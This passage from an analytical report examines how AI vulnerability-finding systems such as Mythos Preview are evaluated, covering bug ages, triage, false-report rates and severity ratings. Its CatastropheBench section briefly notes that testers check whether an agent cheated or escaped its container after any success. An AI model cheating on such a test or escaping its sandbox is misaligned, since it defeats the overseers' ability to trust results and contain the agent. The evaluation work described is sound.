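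Small models did much worse on a subtler flaw, the one Mythos Preview had found in OpenBSD's network code. Only one of eight fully explained the flaw, though each was given the relevant code, and another called the code secure. Fort acknowledges that the prompts often contained hints and that the single-function results are an upper limit on what the models would achieve in an unaided search. AISLE sells a competing system, so it has an interest in concluding that the system matters more than the model.

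Carlini replied, in emails that flyingpenguin summarises, that Anthropic had presented the FreeBSD case as a demonstration of writing an exploit, not of finding a flaw. This is partly fair, since Anthropic's post lists the case under exploitation. But the post also says the model identified the flaw fully autonomously, so AISLE was entitled to test that claim. AISLE's results show that recognising this flaw in the right function is easy, but not that the small models would have reported it first.

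*We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models*, by another security company, Vidoc Security, has the same limitation. Vidoc ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on a selection of flaws that Anthropic had already made public. Later repetitions will be even harder to interpret because newer models may have trained on the advisories and on these replies.

### Missed flaws and moving targets

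A search of current software can't show what share of the flaws a model found, because nobody knows the total. Later finds show at most that an earlier search missed something. AISLE's *Control Is the New Frontier in Security AI* reports vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, curl and FreeBSD that remained after Mythos had scanned the code. Mythos may have missed some of these and found others that Anthropic hadn't yet reported, since Anthropic's human checks are slower than its searches.

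The software also changes between searches. daniel.haxx.se's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) explains that before Mythos examined curl, the maintainers had already used AI tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI, which led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes. Mythos therefore searched a cleaner program than the earlier tools did, so a low count would not mean it was worse. To compare the tools fairly, someone would have to run them all on the same old version, where many of the flaws are now public.

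Even when the program stays the same, the results depend heavily on how many times the tester runs the system. Anthropic ran its system about a thousand times on OpenBSD, for less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

Carlini and colleagues got closer to a repeatable score by running several models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects. They graded the worst crash each model produced on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached level 1 in 150 to 175 cases, level 2 in about 100 and level 3 in one. Mythos Preview had 595 crashes at the lowest two levels and reached level 5, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched programs. The scores are useful for comparing models, but they count crashes rather than distinct flaws, and a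 crash at the lowest levels may well have been reported already.

Public CVE counts don't reliably measure how well an AI system finds new flaws. Fort reports in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that Anthropic and AISLE each had three FreeBSD CVEs in the same release cycle, and notes that either company may have undisclosed findings. The counts also depend on how long each company searched and what it chose to report.

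### CatastropheBench

CatastropheBench tries to turn the search for unknown flaws into a standing test. Valentine (2026) presented it in July for the security company ZeroPath in *Introducing CatastropheBench*. An agent receives the source code of a current release and tries to achieve remote code execution, which means getting the target to run a program the agent chooses, from outside the target system. The first targets include the web servers Apache and nginx, the databases PostgreSQL and MySQL, and Firefox. The agent has no internet access and gets no hints. ZeroPath hasn't planted any flaws, and some targets may have none that allow remote code execution.

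Before each run of the test, the harness places fresh random values inside the target, where only a privileged program can read them. To score, the agent must make the target run a particular program, which reveals a value and records that it ran. A written report or a crash earns no credit. Reading the target's files isn't enough either, because that would leave no matching record. The agent must then submit one finished attack, which the harness replays against at least one other realistic build of the same software, and the attack must work on every build.

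The expected score is zero. Valentine treats anything higher as an emergency. The testers stop the run, reproduce the result, check that the agent didn't cheat or escape its container, and tell the software's maker. ZeroPath publishes the test equipment but keeps successful attacks private. If the equipment fails, the run doesn't count, so a broken setup can't make a model look safe.

These rules solve several of the problems with a one-off search. Testers can give different models identical targets, and a success doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a report. But the threshold is so high that the score will often reveal little, because a model that finds ten lesser flaws gets the same zero as one that finds none. Valentine says a zero applies only to the agents, software versions and time limits in the test.

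A success would still need a check for novelty, because a current release can contain a flaw whose fix is already public but won't ship until the next version, and an agent might have learned of it in training. This becomes more likely the longer ZeroPath keeps the same versions. Updating them reduces this risk but changes the difficulty, so a first success after an update could come from a better model or from a release that is easier to break into.

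## What the age of a bug shows

Announcements of new flaws often give their age. Carlini and colleagues write that many of the flaws Mythos Preview found are ten or twenty years old, and that the oldest, in OpenBSD, is 27. They treat age as a sign of difficulty, because reviewers and automatic tools had years to find the flaw and didn't. But many flaws remain in code for years without being hard to find, and the reported ages can be wrong.

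### Dating a flaw

Bug age is the time between the change that introduced a flaw and the flaw's report. To date that change, developers usually work backwards from the fix. Git can show which earlier change last touched each line the fix altered, and someone then has to check whether that change made the mistake or only moved the line. Linux kernel developers often record which change caused a bug. LWN, a Linux news site, describes the "Fixes" tags they use to link a repair to that change.

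Daniel Stenberg, the founder and lead developer of curl, traces every confirmed vulnerability in the project by hand to the change that introduced it, but even this careful method can get a bug's age wrong. In *A twenty-five years old curl bug*, Stenberg (2024) announced a flaw that had apparently been in curl for a record 9,039 days. More tests showed that a much later change had introduced it, and the flaw lost its record in January 2025.

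Automatic tracing can make a flaw seem older than the software it is in. *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019) calculated maximum ages of more than 6,000 days for some Android flaws, longer than Android had existed. This can happen when a fix also changes an old, unrelated line, such as a comment, and the method dates the flaw by that line. *An Empirical Study on Android-related Vulnerabilities* (2017) checked 20 traces by hand. Thirteen led to a single change, which was correct each time, and the other seven led to several possible changes.

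Some flaws have no single starting date. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) describes a Linux CVE that covers the same omission in several Bluetooth drivers, introduced by five changes over eight years. Another Linux flaw appeared in 2015, disappeared about a year later when a developer tidied the code, and reappeared six months after that. Alexopoulos and colleagues count from the first change that introduced the flaw to the last fix, which gives the greatest age.

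A fix can also introduce a new bug, whose age runs from the date of the fix. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) describes a Linux fix in which a spelling error caused a new data leak that nobody noticed for 1,564 days.

The bug in Anthropic's FFmpeg case has two defensible ages. The underlying mistake dates from 2003, when a developer added support for the H.264 video format. It became a vulnerability only in 2010, when someone reorganised the code. When Mythos Preview found it, the mistake was about 23 years old and the vulnerability about 16. Carlini and colleagues call it a 16-year-old vulnerability. That is the right figure for an argument about how hard the bug was to find, since reviewers before 2010 had no vulnerability to detect.

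The right dates for calculating a bug's age depend on the question. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021) measures how long attackers could exploit a flaw, so it counts from the first affected release instead of the code change that introduced the flaw. A study of how long reviewers had to notice the flaw would count from when the code became public.

### How old vulnerabilities usually are

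Many ordinary finds are ten-year-old flaws, so that age alone doesn't make a find remarkable. Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated ages for 5,436 CVEs in 11 open-source projects written mainly in C or C++, up to 2020. Where nobody had established when a flaw was introduced, they averaged the possible dates, giving more weight to changes that Git linked to more of the lines in and around the fix.

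| Project | Average age when fixed | Median age when fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 2.1 years | 1.6 years |
| FFmpeg | 3.0 years | 2.3 years |
| Firefox | 3.7 years | 3.0 years |
| Linux kernel | 4.7 years | 3.7 years |
| OpenSSL | 7.1 years | 6.9 years |
| Tcpdump | 8.7 years | 8.9 years |
| All 11 projects | 4.1 years | 3.0 years |

These averages are much more reliable than the individual estimates they are based on. When Alexopoulos and colleagues tested their method on 1,171 CVEs with known starting dates, the errors had a standard deviation of more than 900 days, or about two and a half years.

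The ages roughly follow an exponential distribution. If *m* is the average age, the share of flaws that last longer than *t* is:

share = e^(−*t*/*m*)

With an average lifetime of 4.1 years, about 9% of flaws would last more than ten years. You'd expect the same pattern if every flaw were equally hard to find and had the same chance of discovery each year. Some would last a decade by luck, and a ten-year-old flaw would be no harder to find than a new one. The fit doesn't prove that flaws are equally hard to find, because the data combine different projects and leave out undiscovered flaws. It also breaks down after about 5,000 days (nearly 14 years), so it is little help in judging the FFmpeg and OpenBSD cases.

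Bugs were younger in a much larger dataset. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, used "Fixes" tags to date about 125,000 Linux bugs and found an average age of 2.1 years and a median of 0.7. But only 158 of them had a CVE number, so most were probably ordinary bugs. The 4.7 years in the table is a better comparison for a newly found Linux vulnerability.

Qu first looked only at fixes from 2025, which gave an average of 2.8 years, and attributes this higher figure to developers finally clearing a backlog of old bugs. The same backlog affects AI searches. The first scan of a mature program with any new kind of tool can find flaws that have accumulated over decades, even if the tool is only somewhat better than the old ones.

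Qu also reports that developers found none of the bugs introduced in 2010 within a year, compared with 69% of those introduced in 2022. The first figure is hard to believe, since it covers 1,033 bugs. Developers probably weren't using the tags much in 2010, so the quick fixes left no record. Developers have plausibly become faster at finding bugs since then, but the tags can't show how much faster.

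### Curl's record

Finding old vulnerabilities was normal in curl well before the recent wave of AI reports. Stenberg (2017), in *keep finding old security problems*, counted 64 vulnerabilities, of which only 31% had been in public code for less than 1,000 days. The oldest had lasted 6,206 days, or 17 years. Stenberg (2025), in *more views on curl vulnerabilities*, counted 167 by July 2025, with an average age of about eight years and a median of about six. Twelve had lasted more than 20 years.

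Some of the vulnerabilities found in 2026 are very old. Four of the eight that curl published in April were over 20 years old (Stenberg, 2026). The June release fixed 18 more, one of which dates to a version from 22 March 2001, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. But *Daniel's week, June 26, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026) still put the average age at over eight years and the median at over six, slightly lower than before the June release.

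Stenberg (2026), in *Approaching zero bugs?*, suggests using the age of reported bugs to judge whether the tools are running out of flaws to find. Once the tools have found nearly all the old flaws, new reports should concern only recent mistakes, so the age of reported bugs should fall towards zero. Stenberg saw no such fall in April and cautioned that one project is weak statistical evidence.

The running average also changes slowly. After the April release, curl had published 188 vulnerabilities with an average age of about eight years. If all 18 of June's flaws had been brand new, the average would have fallen only to about 7.3 years. Looking at the ages of each release's flaws separately would reveal a change much sooner.

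### Why a flaw can last

The argument from age to difficulty has several steps:

1. The flaw was in the code for many years.
2. During that time, capable people or tools examined the code in a way that could have exposed it.
3. They didn't recognise it.
4. The flaw is therefore hard to find.

A bug's age, if correct, shows only how long the flaw has existed. Carlini and colleagues go further for FFmpeg, writing that the flaw was "missed by every fuzzer and human who has reviewed the code". FFmpeg is one of the most heavily tested programs in the world and H.264 is among its most popular formats, so many people and tools have certainly examined that part of the program. It is less certain that any fuzzer came close to this flaw, because a fuzzer can run for years without generating the kind of file needed to trigger it.

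Linux's USB code shows how misleading "already fuzzed" can be. Alexopoulos and colleagues recount that one researcher reported a batch of USB flaws in 2017 and another in 2019, after resuming the work. A different team then found more with a new tool. Two of the five longest-lasting flaws with known dates in the study were in USB drivers, and each had lasted around 5,000 days. For most of that time fuzzing had not begun, and once it began it covered the code only gradually.

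Qu found that Linux bugs lasted 4.2 years on average in drivers for the CAN bus, a network used mainly in vehicles, but only 1.1 years in BPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel. Qu thinks this is probably because few people test CAN drivers, while BPF has dedicated fuzzing. A bug's age also varies with who fixes it. In Pebblebed's *Who Writes the Bugs?*, which uses the same kind of data, the 1,242 bugs that one developer fixed had lasted only half a year on average.

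Earlier tools may have been unable to examine some code at all. In an October talk, Stenberg said that one advantage of AI analysis is that it isn't restricted to code that builds or to particular platforms (*High volume AI vulnerability reports*, 2026). If a model finds an old flaw in code for an unusual platform, it may simply be the first tool to have examined that code.

A bug may also survive because the affected code is rarely used. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, says that AI tools tend to find problems no user has run into, sometimes in combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. AISLE (2026), which found the 25-year-old curl flaw, says that what remains in curl includes old protocol code and easily forgotten paths. Rare use explains why users didn't run into such flaws, but someone reading the code could still have noticed them. An old flaw also isn't necessarily serious.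 OSV's *CURL-CVE-2026-8932*, the database record for that curl flaw, lists its severity as low.

People may also have seen a flaw and thought it harmless. Qu describes a Linux developer who noticed a missing check in the kernel's packet-filtering code in January 2024. The developer couldn't make the code crash but added a fix. A year later a security researcher found a way around the fix. The original code was then five years old, but somebody had spotted the problem after four years without discovering that it mattered.

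Standards for what counts as a vulnerability have also changed. Stenberg recalls that 20 years ago people reported only the most serious curl problems as vulnerabilities, and the project quietly fixed many smaller ones as ordinary bugs. So some old, low-severity flaws may have gone unreported because reviewers didn't consider them security problems.

If age measured difficulty, the hardest kinds of flaw should last longest, but the evidence is mixed. In Qu's data, race conditions, which appear only when events happen in a particular order, last 5.1 years on average, versus 2.2 years for a simpler type of memory error. But Alexopoulos and colleagues found no significant difference between types of vulnerability within Linux, Chromium or Firefox. Their categories were broad and their sample much smaller, so they could have missed a real effect.

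### Old code and new flaws

Age is also a poor guide to novelty. Stenberg remarks that AI models have trained on curl's code for years, and the same is very likely true of OpenBSD and FFmpeg. But training on the code doesn't give a model the answer when nobody has described the flaw.

An old flaw has also had more time to become public somewhere else, as the FreeBSD mistake did through the 2007 Kerberos advisory. In such cases, greater age makes it more likely that the model had already been exposed to the flaw.

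An old flaw can also become much easier to find once a related one is published. Stenberg reports that as soon as curl announces new CVEs, researchers feed them to AI models to look for similar mistakes or gaps in the fixes. A 20-year-old flaw found the next day may have been hard to find until the announcement made it easy.

A model can't have memorized code written after its knowledge cutoff, but a flaw in that code hasn't yet survived any review, so the next reviewer might have caught it. The June curl release also fixed a password leak that OSV's *CURL-CVE-2026-8926* (2026) traces to the version of December 2024. AISLE found both this flaw, which was about 18 months old, and the one from 2001, but their ages alone don't show which was harder to find.

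### Testing difficulty directly

A flaw's age is better evidence that the project's usual checks were failing to catch it than that it was hard to find. That failure matters to maintainers even if the flaw was easy to find, because the flaw might otherwise have stayed in the code for years more. To show that finding it took unusual skill, an evaluator needs evidence about the search, such as which tests had reached the affected code and whether other tools find the flaw in the same version. Google's fuzzing check on the SQLite flaw that Big Sleep found provided this kind of evidence. That flaw was too new for its age to indicate how hard it was to find.

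There is some of this evidence for the OpenBSD flaw. It entered the system in 1998 with a feature for handling lost network data, and it lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. The code is central to an operating system known for its security, so someone has probably reviewed it. The flaw depends on two mistakes, and the first is usually harmless alone, so a reviewer could have noticed it and moved on. AISLE's small models mostly failed to explain the flaw even when given the relevant code, though they all recognised the FreeBSD flaw, which had also survived for a very long time.

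## Checking whether reported flaws are real and serious

A model that searches current software produces candidates, which are reported flaws that nobody has yet checked. People must then determine which candidates are real, new and serious enough to act on. This step, called triage, has become slower than the search. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidates, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them.

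Companies often sum up their triage in a single percentage, such as the share of findings that proved valid. To interpret it, you need to know what the reviewers checked and how they chose the candidates.

### The steps of triage

Triage starts with reproduction, in which a reviewer tries to trigger the flaw on a working copy of the program. One of six outside firms does this for most of the Anthropic findings that get an independent check. Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, reproduces flaws as part of the search. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a harness in which the model writes a test case for each suspected flaw and runs it. In Mozilla's earlier experiments, models such as GPT-4 only read the code, and they raised too many false alarms to be useful on a large scale.

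The reviewer then looks for the cause. Several crashes can come from one mistake, and a single report can bundle several mistakes. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) tested 24 combinations of model and harness on one program. They describe matching reports to causes as the hardest part of scaling up their study. Three of Anthropic's totals fell between October and November 2026, mainly because the company discovered that many findings it had reported duplicated its other findings.

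Reviewers next check whether an attacker can reach the flaw. Galea Curmi and Wilde count a defect as a vulnerability only if an attacker can trigger it and doing so has a security consequence. A crash caused by a stranger's input qualifies, but the same crash caused by a malformed internal settings file is an ordinary bug. A reviewer can often settle this from the code. But when the protection comes from outside the code, such as from a login system in front of the program, only the people who maintain or run the software can judge.

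The maintainers also decide whether the flaw breaks the project's own security rules. The maintainers of curl, for example, will probably treat a crash that only a malicious server can cause as an ordinary bug. Mozilla's rules are stricter. Firefox handles web pages in a sandbox, a restricted process meant to contain an attack, and Mozilla counts a way out of it as a security flaw even though an attacker would first need another flaw to take over that process.

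A flaw may then receive several severity ratings, usually critical, high, medium or low. The model gives the first, the reviewing firm adds its own, and the maintainers may publish a third. Vulnerability databases sometimes add another.

The last step is to check for duplicates. Anthropic's reviewers look for an existing public fix before they write to the maintainers, who then compare the report with those they have received privately.

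Galea Curmi and Wilde grade each finding by how far it has got:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| T0 | A model has reported the flaw |
| T1 | The same model still accepts the report after rereading the code |
| T2 | A different model has reviewed the report and not refuted it |
| T3 | A proof of concept works on a local copy |
| T4 | The proof works on the vulnerable code but not on the patched code |
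| T5 | The maintainers have confirmed the flaw, or it has a CVE number |

New flaws had to reach T3 to enter the study's main counts. At that level, somebody has shown that the flaw occurs, but the maintainers haven't yet said whether they consider it a vulnerability. Galea Curmi and Wilde acknowledge that maintainers might reasonably accept some of these flaws as known risks.

### Precision and the false-report rate

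Precision is the share of judged reports that are real:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

TP (true positives) is the number of reports that reviewers confirmed and FP (false positives) is the number they rejected. This leaves out reports that nobody could settle, so a team can raise its precision by setting difficult cases aside. Galea Curmi and Wilde use a stricter measure, the false-report rate:

false-report rate = (FP + U + B) / (TP + FP + U + B)

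U is the number of unresolved reports, and B is the number of candidates whose proof was blocked and could not confirm the flaw. Suppose that, of 100 reports, reviewers confirm 80 and reject 10, while 6 remain unresolved and 4 have blocked proofs. Precision is 80 out of 90, or 89%, but the false-report rate is 20% because it includes the ten open cases. If those ten later turn out to be real, the rate falls to 10%.

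The classical false-positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), differs from both measures. TN (true negatives) is the number of harmless items the model did not flag. A tester can count true negatives in the OWASP Benchmark because its makers labelled 1,325 of its cases as safe. *Sifting the Noise* reports that four conventional scanning tools together flagged 1,303 of them, a false-positive rate of 98.3%.

The false-positive rate is hard to measure on live code because nobody knows which parts are safe, and it isn't clear whether to count files, functions or paths through the program. The rate could also be misleading. A model that wrongly flagged 50 of 10,000 harmless functions would have a false-positive rate of 0.5%, even if every report it made was wrong.

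The term "true positive rate" can also cause confusion. Anthropic uses it for the share of reviewed findings that the firms confirmed, which is close to precision. In statistics, it normally means the share of all real flaws that a method detects, which nobody can calculate for a live program either.

In the study by Galea Curmi and Wilde, the false-report rate for vulnerabilities ranged from 5.5% to 34.5%. The models scanned a real program that passes requests between applications and AI models, and its flaws were not public when the scans began. Each model had already removed the reports it judged false, so these rates cover only the reports that remained. The small model Gemma-4-31B had a false-report rate of 63% for ordinary bugs, compared with 21% for vulnerabilities.

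A false-positive rate depends on which reports are checked at least as much as on the formula. *Xint's False Positive Rate* (Leano, 2026) explains how the security company Xint arrived at a rate below 25%. In a scan of OpenSSL, its system flagged 411 possible vulnerabilities and rated 17 critical. A researcher tried to demonstrate those 17 and succeeded with 14, so Xint reports a false-positive rate of 18% for that scan, leaving the other 394 out of the calculation.

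Leano defends checking only the most serious findings because security teams look at those first, and acknowledges that the rate may differ at other severities. The rate is a fair measure for a customer who will read only the top of the list, but it shows little about the accuracy of the whole scan. The 18% may also overstate the share of false reports, because Xint's researchers usually spend 15 to 20 minutes on each finding, and some of the three they couldn't demonstrate may have been real.

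### Anthropic's figures for November 2026

Anthropic publishes counts for each stage of its work on open-source software, so readers can calculate rates using different denominators. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers. An outside firm had checked 1,862 of these before Anthropic reported them, and the other 3,225 went out without that check.

| Count | Divided by | Share |
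|---|---|---|
| 6,009 judged valid | 6,376 reviewed | 94.2% |
| 6,009 judged valid | 37,966 candidates | 15.8% |
| 3,225 sent without outside review | 5,087 reported | 63.4% |
| 3,635 acknowledged by maintainers | 5,087 reported | 71.5% |
| 629 patched | 5,087 reported | 12.4% |
| 629 patched | 37,966 candidates | 1.7% |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. That rate covers only part of triage, because the confirmed findings include duplicates and flaws the maintainers won't fix. Maintainers may decline to fix a flaw because it falls outside the attacks their project promises to resist, or because it is in code that programs don't normally reach. A finding can therefore count as valid even if it is already known, hard to reach or outside the project's rules.

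Quoting 15.8% as the models' accuracy would be just as misleading, because most of the remaining candidates haven't been reviewed. The valid share of all candidates would be 15.8% if all 31,590 unreviewed ones were false, and 99.0% if they were all real. The firms' reviews alone can't narrow that range unless the unreviewed candidates resemble the reviewed ones.

There is good reason to doubt that the reviewed candidates are representative of all candidates. Carlini and colleagues wrote in April that Anthropic sends the most severe findings to its human reviewers first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its programme for securing important software, reports that by 22 May Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of 23,019 candidates high or critical, and reviewers had assessed 1,752 of these. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*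 puts the total reviewed by that date at 1,900. The top two ratings therefore made up about 92% of reviewed candidates, compared with 27% of all candidates.

Help Net Security reports that Echo, a software supply chain company, warns that the 90.8% confirmation rate from May may apply only to the best candidates. That is possible, but the candidates were selected by claimed severity, not by how likely they were to be real. If the two May counts cover the same reviews, the firms confirmed 139 of the 148 lower-rated candidates (94%) and 1,587 of the 1,752 higher-rated ones (91%). The lower-rated candidates were confirmed at a rate at least as high, though 148 is a small sample and Anthropic may have picked those for other reasons.

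Reviewers checked about 4,500 more candidates between May and November, but the models found new ones faster, so the number awaiting outside review rose from 21,119 to 31,590.

The 94.2% figure can't be applied to the direct reports, which Anthropic warns may contain false positives. In April, Carlini and colleagues said that contractors were checking every report before it went out, and promised to announce any change. In May, Anthropic disclosed that it had sent 1,129 unvetted reports to maintainers who had asked for them, evidently because they preferred to do the checking themselves. Mythos Preview had rated 175 of these reports high or critical.

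An acknowledgement means only that the maintainer has responded. A patch is better evidence that a flaw is real and serious, because somebody responsible for the software thought it worth fixing. But 629 is a low estimate of how many reports were worth sending, because patches take time and some maintainers fix flaws without telling anyone.

### What a sanitizer can settle

For memory errors, a sanitizer can make reproduction almost automatic, because the reviewer only has to rerun the same input and see whether the error recurs. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found with Claude Opus 4.6, and Mozilla confirmed them all. They also report no false positives in FFmpeg at the time of writing.

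All 112 reports described real bugs, but about 90 of those bugs were not vulnerabilities. According to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), Mozilla issued 22 CVE numbers for the others and rated 14 of those flaws high in severity. Precision was therefore 100% for bugs of any kind, but about 20% for security flaws that Mozilla considered worth a CVE number.

Anthropic began by checking each finding by hand, but Mozilla, which also wanted the ordinary bugs, asked it to submit all its crashing inputs in bulk, even if it wasn't sure they affected security. The other 90 therefore aren't necessarily misjudgments by Anthropic. The 14 serious flaws were equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025, according to Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*.

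A confirmed memory error can be a vulnerability without being very dangerous. The 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw lets an attacker write a few bytes outside the intended area of memory. Carlini and colleagues don't consider it critical because they think it would be hard to turn into a working attack.

Sanitizers don't help with logic flaws, such as the broken permission rules in AnonVul. Anthropic's public list includes a way to log in to the chat program Rocket.Chat as an administrator without a password, and a way to forge certificates that the encryption library wolfSSL would accept. To confirm flaws like these, a reviewer has to know what the program should have refused and show that the program allowed it. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because they are easy to verify, so their record of no false positives can't be assumed to hold for logic flaws.

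### Mozilla's 271 flaws

Mozilla later ran the search itself and announced that Claude Mythos Preview had identified 271 security bugs, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Its engineers rated 180 of them high, 80 moderate and 11 low. This is stronger evidence of importance than the 112 confirmed crashes, because the maintainers had already applied their own security rules. But the two results don't show how much better the newer model was, because the 112 were everything Anthropic submitted, while the 271 were what remained after Mozilla's harness and staff removed false alarms and duplicates. Mozilla doesn't report how many candidates it discarded, so nobody can calculate a false-report rate from its account.

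Mozilla's engineers normally give a flaw a high rating based on the type of error a sanitizer reports, without requiring a working attack. They assume that an attacker could exploit any such error with enough effort. This saves them from testing each one and makes them less likely to dismiss a dangerous flaw, but some of the 180 may be impossible to exploit in practice. Most would not be enough on their own to take over Firefox, because the browser has several layers of defence.

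CVE numbers give a very poor count of these flaws. Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* says that only three of the 271 warranted one. Mozilla explains that it groups bugs found by its own staff and tools under shared CVE numbers. Firefox 150 had three of these shared numbers, covering 154, 55 and 107 bugs. The total of 316 exceeds 271 because it includes bugs found by other methods, such as fuzzing. Mozilla also credited Anthropic with three separate CVEs, but those came from earlier reports. Whichever three the Alliance meant, the low count reflects how Mozilla assigns CVE numbers and doesn't mean that the other 268 flaws were unimportant.

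### Why severity ratings agree and disagree

In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that human reviewers gave the same severity rating as Claude in 89% of 198 reports, and were within one level in 98%. Echo later compared Mythos Preview's ratings of 27 CVEs with the published ratings. The two differed for 14 CVEs, and the model's rating was too high for 13 of those. Only one of the eight flaws that Mythos Preview had rated critical kept that rating.

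Both results can be correct because different people made the judgements. Anthropic's contractors rated the 198 reports. The published ratings came from the maintainers and independent scoring, and maintainers often know about conditions that don't appear in the source code.

Help Net Security describes two flaws that Mythos Preview rated as more severe than the software's maintainers did. The model rated a flaw in Temporal, a system for running long business processes, as critical because it let an attacker interfere with other users' work. Temporal's maintainers rated it low because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential and could affect only work they knew about. The model also rated a flaw in the storage program MinIO as critical, while an outside firm rated it high and the maintainers rated it medium. That attack also required powerful access from the start,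 and it let the attacker read data but not change it.

The mix of ratings also matters. Anthropic's November figures compare Claude's rating with the outside firm's for 1,868 findings:

| Claude's rating | Findings | Firm agreed | Firm rated lower | Firm rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 302 | 170 (56%) | 132 | 0 |
| High | 1,128 | 1,079 (96%) | 35 | 14 |
| Medium | 404 | 367 (91%) | 2 | 35 |
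| Low | 34 | 27 (79%) | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 1,868 | 1,643 (88%) | 169 | 56 |

The overall agreement rate is 88% mainly because Claude rated most of these findings high-severity and the firms nearly always agreed with those ratings. But they lowered 44% of its critical ratings. Critical ratings made up 30% of Echo's cases (8 of 27) but only 16% of the findings in the table, so you'd expect more disagreement in Echo's sample.

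But this explains only a small part of the gap. If the firms' rates of agreement applied to Echo's mix of 8 critical, 15 high and 4 medium ratings, about 22 of the 27 would match, or 83%, but only 13 did. The difference is too large to be chance, so it must come mostly from who rated the flaws or from which flaws had been published by then. The 27 were among the first to be published and may not be typical.

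Anthropic's figures also suggest that the 89% depended on which reports were sampled. By late May, reviewers had confirmed as real 1,587 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, but they rated only 1,094 of those high or critical themselves, so exact agreement on these findings was at most 69%. In the November table, by contrast, the firms kept 96% of such findings at high or critical.

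The models may have become better at judging severity, but selection is at least as likely an explanation. The November table covers only findings on Anthropic's disclosure ledger, and its total is almost the same as the 1,862 findings reported after outside review. Anthropic prioritizes reporting critical and high-severity findings, so it is less likely to have reported those that a firm lowered to medium yet. Disagreements over unreported findings would be missing from the table.

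Published ratings aren't a perfect standard either. CVSS, a common scoring system, combines eight judgements about a flaw. NIST, the American agency that runs the NVD vulnerability database, checks how other organisations apply it. In NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulnCheck as of 08/19/2026* (2026), the agency agreed with the security company VulnCheck on 261 of 320 of these judgements, or 82%. For one flaw, they disagreed about how difficult the attack was and whether it crossed a security boundary. A different human rater might have agreed with some of the 14 mismatched ratings. But 13 of the 14 mismatches went in the same direction, whereas random disagreement would produce errors in both.

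Galea Curmi and Wilde also found from maintainers' feedback that models usually overstate severity. A security team that sorts flaws by the model's ratings will therefore put some of the wrong ones at the top. The model's "high" ratings have proved much more accurate than its "critical" ones.

### Models as filters

Since people can't review every candidate, developers also use models to discard weak reports. Anthropic's harness ends with another model call that checks whether each finding is real and important enough to pass on. Such a filter can let a false report through or discard a real flaw. The second mistake is harder to notice because nobody sees the discarded report.

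*Sifting the Noise* used the OWASP Benchmark, where the right answers are known, to measure how many false alarms models remove and how many real flaws they wrongly dismiss. The best setup, Claude Sonnet 4 working as an agent, removed about 94% of the false alarms but also dismissed 314 of the 1,411 real flaws it examined, or 22%.

The share of flaws the agent dismissed depended heavily on their type. It dismissed about 1% of database injection flaws, where it could trace an attacker's input through the code to a dangerous command. It dismissed 77% of weak encryption flaws and 85% of weak hashing flaws. Judging these requires knowing which methods are still safe, and the agent often treated the warnings as advice about good practice. A team that let this filter delete warnings automatically would lose most of its findings about encryption.

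The benchmark also inflates the filter's precision, because about half its cases are vulnerable. After filtering, roughly 93% of the remaining warnings would be real. If only 10% of the original warnings had been real, that figure would be about 57%. The agent would judge individual warnings just as well, but many more of them would be false.

GPT-5 and DeepSeek Chat, both run in the OpenHands agent framework, made opposite mistakes on 50 warnings from real Java projects. GPT-5 caught 28 of the 30 false alarms it judged but dismissed 12 of the 18 real flaws. DeepSeek Chat dismissed no real flaws but caught only 12 of 31 false alarms. One researcher supplied most of the correct answers, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the contrast is large. The number of false alarms a filter removes is therefore of little use without the number of real flaws it dismisses.

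The earlier comparison on newer C and C++ code showed that tools can make a filter much better. To find out why, the researchers gave Sonnet 4 the same files the agent had opened, all in a single prompt. It still caught only 8 of the 22 false alarms, far fewer than the agent. The agent therefore seems to have gained from deciding what to look at next as it learned more, and not only from seeing the right files.

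Models don't always check warnings better when they work as agents, however. On the OWASP Benchmark, DeepSeek Chat correctly dismissed 145 false alarms when it answered from a single prompt, but accepted them when it worked as an agent. It had started looking for anything wrong with the code, such as error messages that revealed too much, instead of checking the specific warning. Some of these other problems may have been real, but they didn't make the original warning correct.

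A model checking its own reports may also repeat the misunderstanding that produced them, and so accept false ones. Galea Curmi and Wilde tested the opposite risk, that the model would reject correct reports. They reviewed 1,232 reports that 12 models had explicitly discarded over two runs each, and judged 680 of them to be real.

Many of the 680 reports were duplicates of reports the same model had kept. When each flaw is counted once per run, the models kept 3,979 confirmed flaws and lost 455, or about 10%. Other models did part of this later review, but Galea Curmi and Wilde also required a working proof before they added a new flaw to the confirmed list.

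The share of real flaws that models discarded when checking their own reports varied widely, even between models with similar false-report rates. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 had the lowest false-report rate in the study, 5.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 5.9%. Sol kept 98% of the real flaws it had found, while DeepSeek kept only 77%.

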